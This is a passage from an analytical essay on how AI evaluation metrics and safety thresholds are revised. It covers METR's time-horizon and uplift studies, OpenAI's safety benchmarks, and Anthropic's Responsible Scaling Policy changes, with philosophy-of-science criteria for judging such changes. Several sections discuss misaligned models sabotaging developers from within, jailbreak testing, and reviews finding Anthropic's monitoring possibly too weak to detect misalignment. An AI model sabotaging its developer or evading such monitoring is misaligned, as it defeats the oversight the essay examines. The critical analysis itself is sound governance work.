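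METR's switch to version 1.1 changed the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, so the choice of tasks seems to affect the trend more than these choices about human times. Errors that grow with task length could also distort the trend. METR has measured human times for very few of its longest tasks, and if it overestimates how long those tasks take, the newest models will seem to be improving faster than they are. METR may also have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

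Even on a consistent scale, equal increases may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate how difficult the 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In version 1.1, the GPT-4 models of 2023 had horizons of about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so some of the growth between them came in the range where difficulty hardly increased.

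By early 2026 the new suite was also running out of hard tasks. METR described it as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*, and in May added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

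According to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the updated suite includes much longer tasks, and the best models can now complete ones that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with an earlier figure of roughly four months. Unless both figures use the same tasks and models, this comparison has the same weakness as the one between 165 and 131 days. Most of the human times in the updated suite are estimates, so the top of the scale is still uncertain.

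METR also added work that a program can't score, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's own staff could use. Staff judged the results and found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use. Adding these tasks extends what the metric measures from completing well-defined work to exercising judgement, so a combined score would not be comparable with earlier scores.

### When the protocol stays the same but the participants change

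A measurement can also drift when nobody revises the test. METR has run two experiments on whether AI tools help experienced programmers work faster on open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers recorded how long each task took, and METR compared the times with and without AI.

In the first study, which covered February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found the opposite:

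| Study and group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second study are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the tools had probably improved, which could explain the change, but it considers the new figures unreliable because AI had also changed who took part and which tasks they submitted.

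More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20 hours.

Leaving out tasks that developers are unwilling to do without AI probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. If AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 70% on the other three, it saves 28% overall. If the developer holds back those three, the study will find a saving of only 10%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. It gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, so the estimand has become the effect of AI on tasks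 that people are still willing to do without it.

The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. METR's first study gave some reason to doubt this, because it found that developers' own estimates of their speedup could be quite unreliable. But developers can overestimate how much AI helps in general and still be right about which tasks it helps with most. METR therefore has good reason to call its result a likely lower bound, but we can't tell from the data how far the true effect is above it.

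Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the average time without AI is too short, which again hides some of the benefit. It is harder to tell whether other problems make the benefit look larger or smaller. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of task.

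METR had also changed parts of the protocol. It had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and the new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. Lower pay gives people less reason to put up with working without AI, so it probably worsened the selection effect. METR concluded from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut had contributed. It could test the effect of pay by offering the old rate to a randomly chosen group of developers and seeing whether they held back fewer tasks.

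METR is now considering several replacements:

- It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people avoid working without AI.
- It could give everyone fixed tasks. Developers could then no longer choose what to submit, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work.
- It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.
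- It could rely more on records of how people use AI, on questionnaires, or on tests of AI agents working alone.

These designs measure different quantities, and so do different definitions of the benefit. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) distinguishes AI's benefit on old tasks, its benefit on new tasks, and the increase in the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ substantially. For example, a developer might use AI to build ten small tools that were never worth making by hand. AI may have made that work many times faster, but if the tools aren't worth much, the gain in value is far smaller than the gain in speed.

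A redesign is justified, because repeating the old study would probably exclude even more of the keenest AI users. But METR has seen the results and said it expects the true speedup to be larger. That gives it a reason to look less hard for faults in a new design that shows a large speedup than in one that shows none. Outsiders should be suspicious if METR tries several designs and reports the largest speedup as its main result, or if it compares a result from fixed tasks with the original 19% slowdown as though both measured the same effect.

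METR has avoided the worst of this so far by publishing the old design's results, including the small and uncertain speedup among new developers, before it had results from a new one. It could go further by registering the next design and its main measure, and by running the old and new protocols side by side with some of the same developers. The old protocol would still be biased, but comparing the two would show how much of any change came from the new design.

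## Changing safety tests and thresholds between model releases

METR never promised to do anything once a model's time horizon reached a certain length, so it could revise the metric freely as long as it disclosed the changes. AI companies have less freedom with their safety evaluations. A company uses a test to measure a risk and a threshold to decide what it must do about that risk, and it can revise either one between models. A harder test can make a new model look more dangerous than the last one when it isn't, and a higher threshold can leave a more dangerous model without new safeguards.

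A threshold is also a promise to outsiders. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 75% or higher on a test of biological knowledge. Its new model scores 77%, and its scientists then find good evidence that the danger starts at 80%. They may be right, but customers, employees and lawmakers have made plans around the 75% threshold, so better evidence doesn't settle whether changing it is fair. The company could keep its word by adding the safeguards to this model and applying the 80% threshold from the next one onwards.

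### Replacing a test that models nearly always pass

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on two sets of requests for content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate speech and advice on committing crimes. A language model grades the responses to both sets, and the score is the share it doesn't judge unsafe. Recent models had scored close to 100% on the older set, so OpenAI created a harder one, the Production Benchmarks, with longer conversations that resemble real use. It said it would soon stop publishing results for the older set.

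The harder set was useful immediately, because it showed that GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI played down both results. On threatening hate speech, it noted that o4-mini did about as badly, although OpenAI had named GPT-4o as the model to compare with. On sexually exploitative content, its researchers read the new model's outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity. That check was one-sided unless they also read GPT-4o's violations, which may have been just as mild.

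OpenAI later explained that it had built the harder set around cases its existing models handled poorly. Choosing prompts this way tends to favour new models, because the test is built around the old models' weaknesses. GPT-5's faster model still did worse than GPT-4o in several categories, which makes those results more convincing.

Dropping the older set could, however, hide a later decline in safety. A capability test has little further use once it can no longer rank models, but developers want to keep safety scores near 100%, and an old safety test can still show when they fall. If a later model fell from 99.5% to 97% on ordinary harmful requests, its rate of unsafe responses would have risen sixfold. A test of unusually difficult conversations might not detect this. OpenAI can still run the old set privately, but outsiders won't see a decline unless OpenAI reports it.

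The best argument for dropping the old test is that small differences between scores near 100% often come from noise or grader mistakes. That is a good reason not to rank models by those differences. But with very little effort, OpenAI could keep publishing one line of results from the old test and set in advance a score below which it would investigate.

### Merged categories and small samples

By May 2026, when OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it was reporting only the harder set for these categories. The results include the following, with an asterisk for a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant:

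| Responses that weren't unsafe, by version of GPT Instant | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 95.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 98.1% | 100% | 94.3% |
| Hate, now including harassment | 92.3% | 85.2% | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| Gore, formerly called violence | 84.4% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 70.3%* |
| Sexual content | 93.2% | 94.0% | 85.7% | 80.6%* |
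| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4% | 90.8% | 84.5% | 81.0% |

These scores don't measure how often the models respond unsafely in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and tested the models without the extra safeguards in its products.

OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories because they overlapped. Merging can hide a change in one of them. If the safe rate fell from 90% to 80% on 100 hate prompts and rose from 80% to 88% on 100 harassment prompts, the merged score would fall only from 85% to 84%. OpenAI also lists older models under the merged category, so readers can compare the four models in the table, but they can't compare the new "hate" score with one in an earlier system card.

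OpenAI renamed the "violence" category "gore" without changing the test. The new name is more accurate because the category covers graphic descriptions and excludes help with violent acts. But this category also had the largest fall in safety, with its unsafe rate more than doubling from 13.3% to 29.7%. A reader looking only for "violence" would have missed that, so it matters that OpenAI explained the new name beside the table.

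To check which changes were significant, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which is designed for two models that answer the same prompts. It uses only the prompts on which one model was safe and the other was unsafe. If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either one. Suppose a new model is safe on seven fewer prompts out of 100. The p-value is 0.04 if it did worse than the old model on eight prompts and better on one, but about 0.3 if it did worse on 20 and better on 13, although the two models' scores are the same in both cases.

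OpenAI described the new model as "comparable" to the old one wherever the difference wasn't significant, but a small test can easily miss a real decline. The extremism category shows how small these tests may be. GPT-5.3 Instant was safe on every prompt, so any failure by GPT-5.5 Instant was new. Assuming OpenAI scored each prompt once and used the usual 5% level, a non-significant result means there were at most five failures, since six would have given a p-value of 0.03. Five failures are 5.7% of about 88 prompts, so the category can't have contained many more than that.

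Comparing each model only with the one before can also miss a gradual decline. On sexual content involving minors, the unsafe rate rose with every release, from 7.6% to 19.0%. OpenAI tested only the last increase for statistical significance, and it wasn't significant. Some of the overall rise may be noise, but OpenAI could easily have checked by testing against GPT-5.1 Instant.

OpenAI was more thorough when it changed the scoring of HealthBench, its test of health advice. Longer answers tended to earn more points, so OpenAI adjusted scores for length. It recalculated the older models' scores and published them with and without the adjustment. The adjustment reduced GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8.

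GPT-5.5 Instant also did worse than its predecessor on a new jailbreak test in which simulated attackers adapt during a conversation. OpenAI called this result "directional rather than definitive" and said it expected the comparison to change as it improved both the test and its models. If it changes both at once, it will need to run GPT-5.5 Instant on the revised test to compare it with the newer model.

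### Anthropic's early thresholds

These revisions changed what readers could learn about a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, also set out what the company would do about the results. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

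The policy set out safeguards in AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a copy. The main revisions were as follows:

| Date | Version | Timing | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | 2.0 | A week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Replaced specified tests with a general case that a model is below the thresholds |
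| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Seven weeks before Claude Opus 4 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Two weeks after a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Ended the unilateral commitment to pause |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4 | A week before the cut-off date for models in the next risk report | Revised the threshold for automated research |

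In the 2024 rewrite, Anthropic stopped treating an early autonomy threshold as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. The threshold concerned a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt. Reaching it would now lead only to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic reasoned that models at the level it had originally considered would not need ASL-3 protection.

Anthropic also admitted that it had missed some of the original requirements. In three cases, the new version loosened or removed the requirement:

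| Original requirement | What Anthropic did | Rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Finished three days late | Test every six months, or sooner if a model improves enough |
| Use specified tasks to test autonomy | Used different tasks | Make a case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Design tests with a sixfold buffer, to give warning before a threshold | Didn't explicitly do so in one domain | Give informal estimates of future improvement |

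Anthropic said it extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadline had pushed staff to run tests often instead of improving them. That is a better reason than the three-day delay, which didn't require doubling the interval. It also said that the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise buffer. Both are plausible lessons from a year's experience. But the revision also permitted some conduct that had breached the earlier version, and outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the breaches had posed minimal risk. The revision added some requirements as well, including a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

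### Claude Opus 4 and the missing ASL-4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under ASL-3. Eight days earlier, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had narrowed ASL-3's security requirement. The capability thresholds were the same as in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), so the revision affected only what Anthropic had to do once a model crossed one.

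The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model's weights. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. The standard still covered criminals, terrorists and less privileged employees.

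Anthropic called the revision minor and justified it separately for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. For biological and similar weapons, it said the main worry was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It said the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it said the danger was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

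Critics saw Anthropic lowering a requirement just before having to meet it, and the timing supports them. Anthropic's argument about weapons also leaves out the risk that a single thief could publish the weights. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but it can't recall a published model. Still, it is reasonable to design security around the most likely threats, and Anthropic recorded the change publicly before the release. The stated reasons might justify the new requirement, but Anthropic could have given them in October or March, so they don't explain why the change came that week.

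The dispute over ASL-4 was about a missing standard. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so ASL-4 tests were due when it developed an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise seven weeks before releasing Opus 4, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

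Critics objected that no one can see a company fail a standard it hasn't written. Anthropic had written part of the standard in version 2.1, which included a higher threshold for weapons and another for AI research. It said it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards at the weapons threshold and would describe them in a future update. In the next major update, version 3.0, it gave up specifying lists of controls for future levels. It had found such lists "overly rigid" and preferred to set out what a developer should have to argue.

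### Ending the unilateral commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below an existing threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. It met some of the requirements for a model above the threshold by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

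Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, saying it aimed to keep what had worked in the policy and increase transparency. By July, the policy had no threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. The closest threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic handles the risk of sabotage separately, in regular risk reports.

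The bigger change concerned what follows from a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. For the threshold of dramatic acceleration, the difference from version 2.2 is large:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft by states | Required | Recommended for the industry, with ambitious security research planned at Anthropic |
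| If safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay in certain competitive situations, and otherwise consider delaying |

In one of those situations, Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. In another, it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic itself judges whether it has this evidence.

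Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Critics reply that the commitment was valuable because it didn't depend on what others did, and that a company that will pause only if its rivals are equally careful gives them little reason to pause first.

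Defenders also point out that the policy always had an escape clause. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. The footnote shows that outsiders should never have treated the commitment as absolute. But the clause applied only if a rival did this, whereas Anthropic based version 3 on a forecast, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

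Acting on a forecast can fairly be defended, because Anthropic could find out for certain whether pausing alone backfires only by trying it, and by then it might have lost its influence. Still, the argument supports a conditional commitment, and Anthropic could have kept the old promise in force until the condition was met. Its general power to amend the policy doesn't answer the critics either, because the footnote would have been unnecessary if that power were enough to justify any change.

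Version 3 replaced some commitments with public goals. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but missing one doesn't oblige it to pause. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has finished or changed, so readers can check the results against it. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic reported in October that it had met this goal, almost three months early.

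### When does AI research count as automated?

Anthropic revised the threshold for dramatic acceleration several times. In version 2.2, the threshold was two years of average progress in one year, measured in effective computing power, which accounts for both added hardware and better methods. The average for 2018 to 2024 was about 35-fold a year, so two years' worth was roughly 1,000-fold. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. On its website, Anthropic called the April revisions minor, but in the policy's change log it acknowledged that the revision to this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

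In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which AI tools double the rate of progress but only offset a slowdown. It decided that this would not cross the threshold. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI rapidly improves itself, and in this case the trend might just continue at its old pace. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a normal year in which effective computing power grows ninefold, so that doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth. Suppose the easy discoveries run out, and growth would slow to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to ninefold. They have doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before.

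That is a coherent reason, but it makes the threshold a poorer guide to security. A model that doubles the pace of its owner's research would be very valuable to a thief, whether or not the owner's overall progress had accelerated. To meet the July policy's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. The second condition is harder to meet than one based on the average rate for the same period, because the fastest rate can't be lower than the average.

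The revision took effect on 8 July, and the next risk report covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the change near the beginning, but readers also need to know whether the models would have crossed the threshold as worded in June. Judging the same models under both wordings, like backfilling a score, would show this.

### What outside reviewers could establish

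METR reviewed parts of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training.

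They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. In Mayo's terms, the claim of low risk had not passed a severe test, because Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion if the risk had been higher. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

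If the main reason to think a model safe is its limited capabilities, that reason weakens with each more capable model. Revising a threshold can't make up for tests that might miss the danger. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

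METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold for AI-driven acceleration. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. These statements are also compatible, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. The decision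 counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer evidence.

Outsiders can't tell whether the July revision delayed this announcement. METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

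### OpenAI's escape clause

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, the day before it released its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. As with Anthropic's old footnote, outsiders know in advance that the promise has an exception. They can check this condition more easily than a forecast of what rivals might do, because a release is public.

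OpenAI has also applied the safeguards for some thresholds before it had proof that a model had reached them. It defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it activated the safeguards for GPT-5's reasoning model without definitive evidence that the model could do this. In 2026 it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity because of tests at a much higher reasoning setting than the one available to users. Anthropic similarly released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before establishing that the model needed it. Acting early makes a disputed threshold less of a problem, but only while the company can sustain the safeguards.

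### Can a threshold bind the company that wrote it?

The strongest argument for revising thresholds is that companies wrote them before anyone knew what the systems would be like. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned to rule out automated research by checking whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. METR later estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about five hours. Yet Anthropic judged that its successor, Opus 4.6, still couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. If that judgement was right, a company that treated the early checkpoint as the real danger would have acted too soon, perhaps taking effort away from more useful safety work. An early threshold can also be too lenient, and a company that refused to revise it would have to keep following a rule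 it knew was unsafe.

The strongest argument against changing thresholds between releases is that a limit doesn't constrain a company that changes it whenever a model reaches it. If a company keeps its thresholds when they are easy to meet and rewrites them when they are hard to meet, outsiders learn no more from its policy than they would from knowing its interests. They may be worse off than with no policy, because they may have relied on it instead of pushing for laws. The people who decide whether to revise a threshold also know what they would lose by keeping it, which makes it hard for even honest people to judge a reason for changing it.

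Anthropic's record doesn't fully support either side. Its policy did lead it to introduce burdensome protections for Opus 4. But Anthropic withdrew its most demanding commitment, to stop if safeguards weren't ready, while it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached one of its own thresholds. Better knowledge of AI systems might justify new thresholds and tests, but it doesn't by itself justify withdrawing a promise to pause. Anthropic defended that change mainly by pointing to its competitors.

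Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that a company may give up revenue without a binding rule. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and pausing general release is a smaller step than pausing development.

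*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. They would address Anthropic's reason for abandoning its commitment, because they would bind its competitors too. Officials could still correct a threshold that turned out to be wrong, but the company whose model had just crossed it would no longer decide whether to change it.

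## Ways to tell a principled correction from a motivated redefinition

A critic might apply eight criteria to any changed metric. One is whether the person deciding has a stake. Letting officials set a threshold, for example, takes the decision away from the company that gains from changing it. The other criteria are when the evaluators made the change, whether they could see its effect, what reason they had, what they would have done after the opposite result, which systems they rescored, which figures they published, and whether the claim could still have failed.

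These criteria address two separate questions: whether the result influenced the change, and whether the new metric measures the construct better than the old one. A developer who looks for mistakes in an answer key because a score disappointed her is biased, but the mistakes she finds may be real, and a neutral committee may still replace a good test with a bad one.

### The change came before the results

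One test is whether the metric was chosen before the results existed, when nobody could have tailored it to them. This test rightly counts against a developer who picks the best of five measures after seeing all five, but it would also rule out ordinary detective work, in which people form theories after seeing the evidence.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo used to believe that a hypothesis had to come before the data. She changed her mind after someone dented her 1976 Camaro. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) describes looking for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) adds that the police made the driver back into her car again, and that the fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. She had built her hypothesis about the culprit from the same data that supported it, yet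 it is hard to see how she could have been wrong.

Mayo explains this by separating two probabilities. A search for a matching car, if it ends at all, is certain to end with a car that matches, and that does no harm. The probability that matters is that of ending with the wrong car, which is low because so few fins would fit. By contrast, someone who searches 20 unrelated factors for a correlation that is significant at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding one even if none of the correlations is real.

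*Use-Novelty, Severity, and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* (2022) objects that Mayo's account fits our intuitions about good tests no better than the older use-novelty rule did. It argues that legitimate estimation and rigging look alike on her account, since both always produce a hypothesis that fits the data. Mayo answers a similar objection with the example of weighing an object. Scales always show some weight, but accurate scales will rarely show three kilograms if the object doesn't weigh three kilograms, whereas a rigged procedure would give the same answer whether or not it was true.

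That reply works as long as someone knows how often the procedure goes wrong. An auditor of a benchmark can find this out by mixing in questions known to be sound with the suspect ones and counting how many of the sound ones the reviewers reject. If they reject a third of the sound questions, their verdicts on the suspect ones are weak evidence.

The solar eclipse of May 1919 is a harder case, because the researchers set aside a result that contradicted the theory they went on to support. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight passing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), while Newton's physics predicted 0.87. British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Principe, then compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night.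 The figures below come from Mayo's book and Kennefick's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* (2009).

| Instrument | Result in 1919 (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic lens | 1.61 ± 0.45 | |
| Sobral, astrographic lens | 0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The team relied on the first two results and, after calculating the third, discounted it. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour wrote that they saw no decisive reason to dismiss one set of measurements and not the other.

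Mayo replies that the grounds were the quality of the photographs. At 3 a.m. the day after the eclipse, before anyone had measured a star, the observers developed four of the astrographic plates and noted a serious change of focus, which they blamed on the sun heating the mirror. Focus matters because a change in magnification moves stars outwards in the picture, much as gravity does, and astronomers can separate the two effects only if the images are sharp. These images were so streaky that the team measured them in one direction only. The 4-inch lens had stayed in focus, so its plates passed the same standard.

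The discounted plates didn't clearly favour Newton anyway. Kennefick points out that the team also analysed them assuming the images had blurred without a change in magnification, and got 1.52. The 1979 figure is two standard errors above Newton's prediction and less than one below Einstein's.

Dyson, the astronomer in charge of the Sobral data, therefore made a sound decision even though he knew the result. *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), a chapter by Mayo, makes a similar point about evidence older than the theory it supports. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein explained it, and the orbit still counted strongly in his favour.

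A rule chosen before testing can still be motivated by its effect on the score. For example, a developer who knows that her model often runs out of time can decide in advance that time-outs won't count.

### The evaluators couldn't see its effect

Blinding hides the effect of a choice from the person making it. At Fermilab, the Muon g−2 experiment measures how muons, heavy relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. Two physicists from outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its normal rate and kept the exact value secret. The analysts could then correct for equipment faults without knowing whether a correction moved their answer towards or away from the theoretical prediction. They learned the clock rate in 2021, after settling the analysis.

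Physicists searching for the top quark invoked a principle much like the rule that nobody should use the same data both to build a hypothesis and to support it. Staley (2022), in *Novelty, Severity, and History in the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that the principle makes better sense as a requirement that tests be severe, meaning that a false claim would probably fail them. On that view, blinding is one way to make a test severe, and other ways may work as well.

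An evaluator can copy the physicists with little effort by giving reviewers the questions and the answer key without any scores or model names. People who have already seen the scores can use a weaker form of blinding and judge a measure only by evidence that doesn't involve the result. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, simulate a study of whether inflammation causes depression. Three of its four biological markers of inflammation correlate with one another at about 0.3, but the fourth correlates with each of them at less than 0.1. A researcher can suspect the fourth marker on those grounds without looking at depression. Except in contrived cases, choosing markers this way can't systematically strengthen their link with depression.

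This doesn't remove every bias. Even if Petersen and colleagues didn't use the result to choose which items to drop from their questionnaire on redistributing wealth, the result could have influenced their decision to drop any.

Blinding also fails when people can guess whether a change will raise or lower the score. The developer of an unusually cautious model knows without seeing any results that excluding refusals from a science test will raise the model's score. And Dyson's decision about the eclipse plates was right even though he knew the results when he made it.

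### It has a reason independent of the result

People can nearly always find a reason for a change they want, so philosophers of science have tried to say which reasons count. They call a change *ad hoc* if its only merit is that it protects a theory from a fact that contradicts it. Karl Popper allowed scientists to add an assumption to such a theory only if it made the theory easier to test. Imre Lakatos judged a whole series of changes, calling it progressive if each change predicted something new and some of the predictions came true, and degenerating if the changes only explained facts that were already known.

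Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets, but observations confirmed only the first.

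Mayo contrasts the eclipse plates with the theories of Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that cosmic catastrophes had struck ancient civilisations. When a culture that normally kept records had no record of a catastrophe, Velikovsky said its people had collective amnesia. He could say this about any culture without such a record, whether or not it had forgotten anything, so no missing record could count against his theory.

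The same standard works well for metrics. If an evaluator says that a server fault caused 25 time-outs, the server's logs should show the fault, other models running at the time should have stalled too, and the questions should run normally on a second attempt. OpenAI said that some tests in SWE-bench Verified required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If so, correct code that uses a different name should fail those tests, which anyone can check. The complaint that some questions "didn't suit our model" has no consequences that can be checked in this way.

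But a good reason for each change isn't enough. In the earlier example of a one-sided audit, the developer had a checkable reason for dropping each of the 60 faulty problems, but the published score was still nine points too high because nobody had looked for undeserved passes.

The standard is also of little use for judging changes of purpose. An evaluator who starts counting time-outs as failures because real users have deadlines has decided that a different quantity is more worth knowing, which isn't a prediction. That can be a good decision, but she should call it a redefinition, because nothing was wrong with the old figure.

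### It would have followed the opposite result

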